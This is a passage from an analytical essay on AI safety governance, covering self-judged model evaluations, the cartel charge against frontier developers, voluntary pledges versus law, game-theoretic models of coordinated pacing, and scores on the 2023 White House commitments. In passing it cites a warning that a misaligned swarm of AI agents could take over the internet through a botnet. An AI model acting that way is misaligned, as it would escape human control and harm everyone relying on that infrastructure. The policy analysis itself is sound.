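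Most safety frameworks work this way, including the one OpenAI applied to Astra. Anthropic's framework requires a full outside review in some cases, such as when the company has heavily redacted a report on a highly capable model, but Anthropic decides whether the redactions are heavy enough to require a review.

Self-judgement and selective reporting reinforce each other. Suppose a model is over a danger threshold, and a test wrongly clears such models 30% of the time. If the company must accept the result of one test, the model has a 30% chance of being cleared. If the company can run four independent tests and rely on whichever it finds most convincing, the chance that at least one clears the model is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. This can happen without anyone cheating, if staff find reasons to distrust the inconvenient results, and they will be under pressure to do so when a release date is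 near.

Outside evaluators are the obvious remedy, but their value depends on who pays them. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, makes this point with an example from finance in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September 2026. In 1975 US regulators officially recognised three credit-rating firms that were paid by the issuers of the bonds they rated. Those firms later gave their top rating to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The parallel with AI is fairly close. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a standards body that would follow a proposal by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. Hassabis expected most of its funding to come from the industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working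 to create an AI standards body*.

Developers can reply that they know their models best, and that outsiders could not have run many of these tests without their help. They can also point to verdicts that went against their own interests. For example, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and restricted the model as a result. thezvi thinks the safety report on Astra, which Robinson led, was full of alarming findings. If so, OpenAI's readers had the facts, but they had to trust the company's judgement that the model was fit to release.

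### Who gains from a warning

Gomez mainly attacked the motives of the large American developers. He called them "a cartel by any other name" and accused them of using fear to win the right to set everyone else's rules. He was responding to Amodei's call a day earlier for developers to slow down together, which Amodei said would need a narrow waiver of competition law. Gomez cited the car industry as a precedent. In 1985, it obtained an exemption from European competition law by arguing that modern vehicles were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed control over who sold and serviced them.

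Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, shared the suspicion. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, in the Indian Express, reports what he called his personal view that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry". *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, explains how a safety rule could become such a barrier. A developer that helps set the threshold for a dangerous ability also influences when, or whether, a competitor can release its model.

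Warnings may also work as advertising. A company that calls its model too dangerous for general release is telling customers that the model is powerful, and those who do get access receive something exclusive. aicentral gives the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic grants a consortium exclusive access to Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. Anthropic has described the model as far beyond anything the public can use.

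Warnings about AI can even be used to justify building more of it. In a passage that Willison reproduced in September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the warning itself. On 14 September he called the predictions of catastrophe "irresponsible" and said that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "not grounded on science". Gomez, by contrast, accepted that the danger was real but disputed who should write the rules. He wrote that cyber attacks were getting cheaper faster than defences were improving, which is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been telling the public.

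The accusers have interests as well. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. Cohere competes with the American developers, and *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) reports Gomez's warning to countries against depending on foreign AI, a warning that also promotes Cohere. Nvidia has invested in Cohere, according to Axios' *What they're saying* (2023), and BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that Cohere signed Huang's open letter in favour of models that anyone can download, which Anthropic did not sign. Cohere has also made voluntary pledges, joining the White House commitments in 2023 and the Paris declaration in November 2026. These interests don't refute Gomez or Huang, any more than Anthropic's refute Amodei, and because everyone involved stands to gain, pointing to interests won't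 settle the argument.

In August, Amodei had answered a milder version of the charge from Gavin Baker, an investor who said Amodei's warnings were feeding a public backlash, especially against data centres. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reports Amodei's reply that his messages were about equally balanced between risks and benefits, and that the backlash came from a general distrust of companies and governments. He also rejected the assumption that regulation always ends up serving the largest companies. Sacks answered that rich industry groups often do persuade governments to write the rules they want.

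If Baker was right about the backlash, the warnings were strange advertising, since Anthropic needs data centres too. But the whole industry shares the damage, while any reputation for candour goes mainly to Anthropic, so the company could still gain on its competitors. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reported that Senator Moreno had attacked Amodei's "alarmist approach" shortly before the company's stock-market debut. It is unclear whether alarm helps or hurts a share sale. A better test would compare what Anthropic tells the public with what it tells investors, whom it cannot legally mislead. thezvi, in *AI #192*, noticed that the company's filing for the listing differed from its other rhetoric. Some difference is normal in a document written by lawyers, so the test should be whether the company describes the same dangers as equally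 likely to both audiences.

A more specific weakness of the cartel charge is that a cartel works only if the major suppliers join, because customers can otherwise buy from those that stay out. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, argued that Zuckerberg did not want to join one and that technology executives were too competitive to sustain it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that his company did not need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. His statement undercuts Amodei's request, but it also suggests that at least one of the supposed conspirators was not waiting for an exemption.

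Public statements about slowing AI have exposed companies to legal risk, but that risk does little to show whether the companies meant what they said. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI, and had based their complaint on the companies' public statements. A lawsuit over such an agreement threatens companies that meant their statements at least as much as those that did not.

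### Whether pledges keep the law away

At a G7 meeting in 2026, AI executives proposed that governments share some oversight duties with their companies through a common system of standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised governments to agree only if officials and civil society helped write the standards and someone could enforce them. Without those conditions, the companies' scheme could replace public rules. Legislators usually act when voters are worried and a problem seems neglected, and a pledge can make the problem seem to be in hand.

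A pledge that makes a law less likely can do harm even if the companies keep it. Suppose Congress has a 40% chance of passing a law that would halve some risk, for an expected reduction of 20%. Without a law, a fully honoured pledge would cut the risk by 10%. If the pledge lowers the chance of a law to 30%, the expected reduction is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10%, or 22%, and the public is slightly better off. If it lowers the chance to 10%, the expected reduction is 14%, and the public is worse off than without the pledge. The break-even point is a 25% chance. The dispute is therefore about how likely the law was before the pledge and how much the pledge reduced its chances, and neither is easy to measure.

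The federal record around the White House Accord of September 2026 gives only weak support to the claim that it displaced stricter rules. In August, The Indian Express described the Trump administration's approach as a series of ad hoc actions with no tangible policy behind them, and by mid-September Trump was dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes." The prospects for a strict federal law were therefore poor before anyone signed the Accord. Stricter proposals did exist, such as the AI Kill Switch Act and a planned bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar to ban artificial superintelligence. To show that the Accord displaced them, critics would need evidence that they lost support because of it. Delay alone is weak evidence, since the midterm elections were five weeks away and Congress rarely passes major laws just before an election.

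Critics have made a similar argument about a federal bill to protect children who use chatbots. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the bill would exempt developers who had only contextual clues that a user was too young, and that its advertising limits would not cover ads shown after the user's first prompt. Sources on both sides of the debate expected that it would never reach a vote. Sceptics said that even a weak bill could help the industry by making Congress look busy while stronger measures waited. Their argument is about a bill displacing stronger measures, though, and a company pledge might work differently, because politicians who want to look busy can do so without the companies' help.

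Voluntary practice has also led to binding rules in some cases. Biden's executive order came about three months after the first White House commitments and built on the testing that companies had promised. California went further in 2025 with a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which turned a voluntary promise into a duty. Legislators find it easier to require what companies already do, because the companies cannot call it impossible.

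Critics can accept this and still worry about what such laws contain. Spelda and Stritecky objected that the executive order treated training and red teaming as sufficient, when companies already used these methods to build their products. A law that copies a voluntary framework may also copy its gaps. An executive order is also easy to undo, as Trump showed on his first day back in office.

Only Gomez's charge directly attacks the speaker's sincerity. Huang's objection need not, since people can sincerely make bad predictions. Selective reporting and generous self-judgement may be deliberate. Ren and colleagues list public relations among the causes of safetywashing, but they also blame the habit of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety work. Spelda and Stritecky's point about the limits of testing and the argument that pledges can delay laws both hold even if executives mean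 everything they say. A developer could answer many doubts about its motives by opening its accounts and letting its staff speak freely, but its tests would still cover only a fraction of what its models might do.

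## Why one developer's restraint does not assure it of the others

Suppose a developer opened its accounts, let its staff speak freely, and convinced everyone that it meant what it said about safety. It would still know no more about its rivals, and how far it is willing to hold back depends partly on what they will do. People who take this third view of safety statements think that every developer could be sincere and all of them could race anyway, because each is afraid that the others won't stop.

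### Two calls to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models so that safety work can keep up. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (full text in thezvi's post, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would let all frontier developers slow down together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which is probably one reason so many could sign. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

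thezvi quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. xAI was conspicuously missing. These figures give a developer some idea of what staff at rival companies think, but an employee's signature does not bind the employer.

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of one of those companies, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had started to speed up its own development and that the break-in at Hugging Face showed what could go wrong. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought that spending an extra year or two on safety research before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

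Amodei's plan had three steps. Each developer would give embedded outside evaluators access like that of employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators at once, whatever other developers did. He did not commit it to slowing development, which he said required coordination across the industry. The difference makes sense if he was worried about rivals, since they would gain much more from Anthropic slowing down than from it letting evaluators in.

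Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither reply fully endorsed the plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Hassabis also expressed support. Within days, Anthropic's main American rivals had publicly agreed with Amodei, but Anthropic still had little reason to think that any of them would train its next model more slowly.

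### Isolation and assurance

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that AI might be safer if everyone slowed down together, but that any company or country that slowed alone would risk defeat. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting, whatever the others do. The facts Axios gives also fit an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the others to.

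The economist Amartya Sen drew this distinction in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), an article about saving for future generations. In what he called the isolation problem, everyone would be better off if everyone saved more, but each person prefers not to, whatever the others do, so they have to be compelled. In the assurance problem, each person is willing to save more if the others will, so they only need to be convinced that the others will.

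John Rawls took up the distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and was less optimistic about doing without compulsion. He thought that people willing to contribute might still need a system of fines and penalties to assure each of them that the rest were contributing. On this account, a company can ask for a law without admitting that it would otherwise cheat, since it may want a reason to trust the others. Amodei's remark that only the law can ensure universal compliance is easy to read this way.

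A small game shows how much assurance a developer needs if it is willing to hold back. The numbers below, which are invented, measure how good each outcome is for one developer, depending on what it and a single rival do. The same numbers apply to the rival.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Restraint by both developers is the best outcome, because the danger falls and neither loses its position. A developer that races alone gains a commercial lead but leaves the danger in place, so its payoff is 3. A developer that holds back alone loses its position and gains little safety.

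Let *p* be the probability that the rival shows restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is worth at least as much as racing only if *p* is at least two thirds.

In the first section's invented example, about 54% of the companies that signed an undemanding pledge were compliant. If the developer in the game is only that sure its rival will show restraint, restraint is worth 2.17 and racing 2.54, so it should race. Among companies that signed a pledge with inspections, about 83% were compliant. At that level of confidence, restraint is worth 3.30 and racing 2.83, so the developer should show restraint. The weak pledge makes a willing developer more confident in its rival, but not enough to change its decision.

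Restraint is harder to justify when a developer has more rivals. Suppose that restraint is worth 4 only if every rival also restrains. With two rivals, each independently 83% likely to comply, the chance that both do is 68%, which is just enough to justify restraint. With three it is 56%, and the developer should race even though each rival looks trustworthy individually.

The result also depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff is 3.5 instead of 3, the developer needs to be 80% confident in its rival's restraint. If it is 5, the expected payoff from racing is 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint for every probability *p*. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and a developer would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint. Only a change in the payoffs would help, such as a law that took 1.5 points from any developer that raced. That would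 turn the game back into an assurance game with a threshold of one half.

Developers may not agree on which game they are playing. Someone who expects a disaster within a year or so will see little value in winning the race, while Huang, who thinks the predictions of catastrophe are baseless, has little reason to value joint restraint. An executive at a company willing to hold back therefore has to judge whether rivals share its fears as well as whether they will keep their word.

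### Whether a promise can supply the assurance

The game theorist Robert Aumann explained in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) why developers in an assurance game may not be able to assure each other by promising restraint. In the game above, a developer that has decided to race gets 3 if its rival shows restraint and 2 if its rival races too. It therefore wants its rival to show restraint, and will promise restraint itself if that would help. A developer that means to show restraint will make the same promise, so a promise is no evidence of which kind a rival is. Aumann's own example used payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0 in place of 4, 3, 2 and 0, so each player needed to be seven eighths sure that the other would cooperate.

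The endorsements of September 2026 did not assure Anthropic that other developers would slow down. A company that intended to keep racing would have been glad to see Anthropic slow down, and could encourage that by writing that Amodei was right. Altman's promise on evaluators is harder to dismiss, because evaluators might discover that OpenAI was racing.

A promise of restraint may provide some assurance. In *Cheap Talk* (1996), the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin call a promise self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if only a speaker who meant to keep it would want the listener to believe it. In the assurance game, a promise of restraint is self-committing, because a developer that expects its rival to restrain prefers a payoff of 4 to one of 3, but it is not self-signalling. Farrell thought self-commitment might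 often be enough in practice, while Aumann thought it was not. In a prisoner's dilemma, the promise has neither property.

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), the economists Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross had laboratory participants play a game repeatedly against changing anonymous partners. A player who chose the safe action earned 800 points whatever the partner did. A player who chose the risky action earned 1,000 if the partner did the same and nothing otherwise, so the risky action was the better choice only for a player at least 80% sure that the partner would choose it too. In the later rounds, no pairs reached the 1,000-point outcome when they could not communicate. When one player could make a non-binding announcement of intention beforehand, 53% of pairs reached it, and when both could, 91% did.

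But a safe player in that game earns 800 either way and has no reason to mislead anyone, so Aumann's objection doesn't apply. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton (2001) compared that game with one in which a safe player did better if the partner took the risk, just as a racing developer does better if its rivals hold back. Communication was much less effective in the second game, as Aumann had predicted.

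The results in Gary Charness's *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) were more favourable to promises. He also gave players a reason to mislead and let one of them send a message. Pairs often reached the better outcome when the sender wrote the message before choosing an action, but less often when the sender had already chosen. People seem to take a promise more seriously when they make it while still deciding what to do. If companies are at all similar, a promise to slow down means more from a developer that has not yet scheduled its next training run.

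Promises can also affect behaviour when breaking them pays. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Charness and Martin Dufwenberg gave one participant a choice between keeping $14 and accepting $10 so that a partner who had trusted them would probably earn something. Without messages, 44% accepted the $10. When they could first write to the partner, 67% did, though a third still took the $14. These participants were individuals playing for small sums. An executive who felt bound by a promise would also have to persuade a board and shareholders who had never made it.

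### Why it matters that the statement is public

Assurance also has to be mutual. A developer holds back only if it expects its rival to do so, and the same is true of the rival, so each has to consider what the other thinks. This is easiest when the relevant facts are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. A public announcement can create common knowledge in one step, which private messages generally can't do even if many of them get through.

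The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed why in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). In an AI version of his argument, two developers normally race, and would gain from joint restraint only if a certain danger were real. One discovers that it is real and privately messages the other. Their computers automatically confirm every message, including confirmations, but each message has a small chance of getting lost.

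A developer that receives no message assumes there is probably no danger, so it races. If the sender gets no confirmation, either its message or the confirmation was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because a confirmation can be lost only if the message arrived. The sender should therefore think it less than 50% likely that its rival knows about the danger. It needs a probability of two thirds to hold back, so it races too.

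The rival may in fact have received the message, sent a confirmation and heard nothing more. By the same reasoning, it should think that the sender probably never got the confirmation and is therefore racing, so the rival races too. The argument repeats at every later stage, and neither developer restrains itself however many confirmations arrive. Rubinstein did not think that real people would reason this far, and most people would be satisfied after two or three confirmations. But the underlying worry, that the other side may not be sure of one's own restraint, is realistic. In experiments by Kyle Thomas, the psychologist Steven Pinker and colleagues (*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, 2014), people were more willing to take a risk that depended on a partner when both had heard about the opportunity over a loudspeaker than when each had learned of it privately.

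A meeting can create common knowledge among the people in the room, so private contact between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may reassure those three about one another, but it does nothing for xAI, Meta or the Chinese developers. The July statement reached everyone at once. All the developers then knew that many senior people at rival companies found the pace frightening and felt unable to slow down alone, and they knew that the others knew this too. Employees may have suspected it before, but an executive could now raise the subject without looking weak or eccentric. thezvi and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo both took the level of support as a reason for hope in itself, and Kokotajlo revised his probabilities for how the future would go, largely because of the statement.

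It became common knowledge that people had signed the statement, but not that their employers would slow down. Public statements can also destroy assurance. Trump rejected Amodei's call on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's development. Those replies became common knowledge too, as did Musk's prediction that research would not slow.

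### Racing and pacing with a shared danger

The small game leaves out time. Real developers can watch each other, speed up, and slow down again, and the danger changes as they do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that choose a development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. There is no danger until the more advanced company goes beyond the level that safety research has reached. After that, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits, and the risk grows or stays the same as the gap widens.

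Each company's profits rise with its own capability, at a rate *α*, and fall with its rival's, at a smaller rate *β*. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safe level worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing risk. What the companies do in equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither gains by changing its strategy, depends on where that number falls:

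- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

If *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5 the companies face no dilemma, because racing is more profitable than pacing for both. The public might still prefer pacing, since the model counts a disaster only as lost profits. Above 1 the danger is so great that a leading company would hold back for a while even if its rival never did, so it needs no assurance.

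In the range in between, the companies are in an assurance game. With the same danger and the same profits, they may pace or race depending on what each expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one company has a small lead. If the leader stays at the safe level while its rival catches up, and the rival then paces too, both end up permanently safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Its payoff is then 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start, so a leader that expects its rival to keep racing will race too.

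Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient companies all favour pacing in this model. This suggests that a warning can help even if nobody trusts the company that issues it. If a developer convinces its rivals that the danger is greater than they thought, racing may no longer be the only equilibrium, and pacing may become possible. Evidence convinces rivals better than rhetoric does, and the Hugging Face incident probably did more to convince them than any essay.

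Companies build models that their rivals cannot see. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between developing a capability and deploying it, with rivals finding out only at deployment. Under pacing, each company holds back because the other would respond to cheating by racing. With a lag, a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. In the range where expectations matter, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough, provided that the danger never rises so high that racing is no longer a credible response.

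With the same numbers in their formula and an assumed constant hazard of 0.9 beyond the safe level, pacing is worth 0.400 to each company. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival detects it immediately, 0.395 if it stays hidden for half a unit of the model's time, and 0.410, more than pacing, if it stays hidden for a full unit. The unit does not correspond to any particular number of months. Anthropic and OpenAI both found the encryption weaknesses with unreleased models, and OpenAI resumed its paused training three weeks before saying so. Such lags matter even between companies that have done nothing wrong, because neither can rule out that the other has. Fudenberg and Koh note that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag.

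### How little one developer's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race in calendar time and probabilities. It covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing to spend on making models more capable. Finishing earlier gives a developer a better chance of a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three.

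In his baseline, the three racing developers use 50% of their computing for capability research and finish the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule set to maximise their joint value would cut that share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

The gap arises because each developer ignores most of the harm it does to the others. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. He measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. This is not the same as the chance of catastrophe, since a cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance. Under a shared rule, developers would accept a month's delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.0025, which matches the monthly loss from waiting. A racing developer requires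 a reduction of 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 is the same loss from waiting, 0.005 arises because the developer counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.075 comes from the fear of losing the prize.

Now suppose that one developer adopts the strict limit by itself. Its two rivals do slow down, but only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Milder restraint does even less:

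| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one restrains | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, one developer's restraint achieves between 27% and 30% of what the same limit would achieve if everyone followed it. Gan also thinks a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because every signatory would gain by speeding up again. He does not expect the White House Accord to slow the race either, since it leaves each company free to choose its speed. If the Accord's audits led every developer to devote five times as large a share of its computing to safety, developers in the model would race harder in response, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

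These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racers would spend exactly half their computing on research. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the gain from the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The calibration fails if the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed. The conclusion that one company's restraint achieves a fraction of what a common rule would is more robust than any of the numbers.

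The developers in Gan's model are closer to Sen's isolation problem, while those in Fudenberg and Koh's can face an assurance problem, mainly because the models differ in what rivals can see and do. Gan has each developer choose one research share for the whole period, so nobody can respond to a cheat. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies watch each other and can threaten to race later. Whether promises between real developers can hold therefore depends a great deal on how quickly they would notice a broken one.

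### "If we stop, others will go on"

Developers often justify continuing by saying that their rivals would go on anyway, which is partly right. In Gan's model rivals do go on, but more slowly, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the political scientists and economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn found in another model that if one company can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well. Gan agrees only in part. Near the point where all the developers are equally fast, he finds that rivals slow down in response to restraint if the prize is large enough, and speed up if it is smaller.

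The defence's strongest point is how much a company would lose by restraining itself. By Gan's formulas, a developer that adopted the strict limit alone would finish about four years after its rivals and have roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize. Few boards would accept that for an 18-point reduction in a risk they share with everyone else. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that companies may keep racing even when the expected value of winning is negative, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. A chief executive could therefore sincerely believe the race is a mistake and stay in it, so continued racing is weak evidence that the warnings are insincere.

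It matters whether the other developers are American or Chinese. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that pausing was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Axios reported fears among American developers and policymakers that openly available Chinese models were closing the gap. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for pacing to endanger the Western lead, and thezvi also considers the lead larger than Amodei does. If Alberto and thezvi are right, American developers have room to slow somewhat without Chinese participation, and the excuse that others will not slow down applies mainly to their American rivals, who are easier for them to talk to. However, Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed the July statement, thought coordination could begin with the United States and China alone.

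The defence also helps to make itself true, because each time an executive repeats it in public, rivals have another reason to expect that developer to race. That doesn't make the belief unreasonable, since a developer that thinks its rival is only 54% likely to comply should race in the game above. But while the argument excuses a developer for refusing to stop alone, it doesn't explain why one would refuse to stop together with its rivals.

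Developers who say they can't stop because their rivals won't should be able to say whether they would stop if everyone else did. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want a pause that bound all the relevant parties. Amodei gave two further reasons against a pause, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, and both would still apply if every country took part. If those reasons are decisive for him, no assurance about rivals would make Anthropic pause. Pacing is different, because he says he wants developers to slow down together, and rivals do seem to be the obstacle to that.

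### Conditional commitments

A developer can make a conditional commitment, a promise to act if others are shown to be doing the same. The website AI Lab Watch recommends these for measures that would be good if every developer took them but burdensome and ineffective if only one did. It also recommends that the developer explain how it could get the assurance it needs. Without that explanation, a promise such as "We will slow down if the others do" leaves unclear what would count as enough assurance.

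In the assurance game, a developer that restrains only after checking that its rival is restraining gets 4 if the rival does and 2 if it doesn't, so it never gets the 0 that comes from restraining alone. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, its average payoff is 2*p* + 2, which is at least as good as the *p* + 2 it gets from racing. It therefore no longer needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will restrain before it offers to do so. Mutual conditional commitments also help in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is worth 5. If both developers restrain only when they can verify the other's restraint, neither can race alone, and the realistic choice is between mutual restraint, worth 4, and mutual racing, worth 2.

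All of this assumes that the check is quick and reliable. If a rival can pass it and then race in secret, it gets the payoff of 5 until it is discovered, which is the same problem Fudenberg and Koh describe. Two developers could also wait indefinitely for each other to go first. Treaties commonly avoid this by taking effect once a set number of countries has ratified them, and developers could similarly set a common start date.

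In *Coordinated pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI propose a scheme of this kind for dangerous discoveries. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, and the other participants, once notified, pause too. They resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. A developer that finds a danger in its own model loses less by admitting it, because its rivals stop too. But the scheme also gives every participant a reason not to find anything, or to argue about what counts as a failure.

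OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. OpenAI would decide whether a rival met that description, so rivals could hardly rely on the promise.

An insincere developer can also promise to slow down on a condition that it expects never to be met. If China is unlikely to agree to inspections, a company that intends to race could promise to slow down once every developer in the world has submitted to inspection, without expecting to have to do so. Promising to slow by a stated amount if four named American companies do the same, with named evaluators confirming it, would be much riskier for such a company, because the others might accept.

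They might also be sued for accepting. When several developers publicly offer to slow down in exchange for one another's restraint, they are doing something close to what the four consumers alleged in their competition lawsuit. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei asked for a waiver of competition law, but he also wanted developers to start setting standards together voluntarily in the meantime, because laws take time and AI is moving quickly.

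## Do developers keep the promises they publish?

A developer's offer to slow down if others do is reassuring only if developers generally keep their promises. Several groups have checked whether they do. Developers have a better record on promises that are easy to keep than on promises that could delay a model.

### The White House commitments

The most detailed study of a single pledge is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments of 2023. Fifteen of the companies signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024.

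The commitments are loosely worded, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. For example, the companies had promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. A company could earn one point for describing how it secures the weights, one for a programme to detect threats from insiders, and one for limiting access to staff who need it. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

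OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple scored lowest, with 13%. Wang and colleagues report an average of 52% in the published abstract and 53% in another version of the paper.

The average score for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (In the other version's tables, the average is 23%, entirely because Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets full marks instead of none.) Weak security can undo a company's other promises, since a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards with a little extra training.

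Some high scores mean less than they seem to. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that make neither got the points automatically. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 84%. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned one for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The researchers also gave points for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

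The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies were already doing much of what they pledged, and the scores can't show how much signing changed what any company did.

The study's main limitation is that it scores only what companies disclose. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish any evidence, so a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. A company might protect its model weights well and say nothing about it, because describing a defence can help an attacker. As an invented example, suppose half of all companies protect their weights well, and 40% of those publish enough to earn a point, compared with 5% of the rest.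 A company that earns the point is then about 89% likely to have good security, but one that doesn't is still about 39% likely to.

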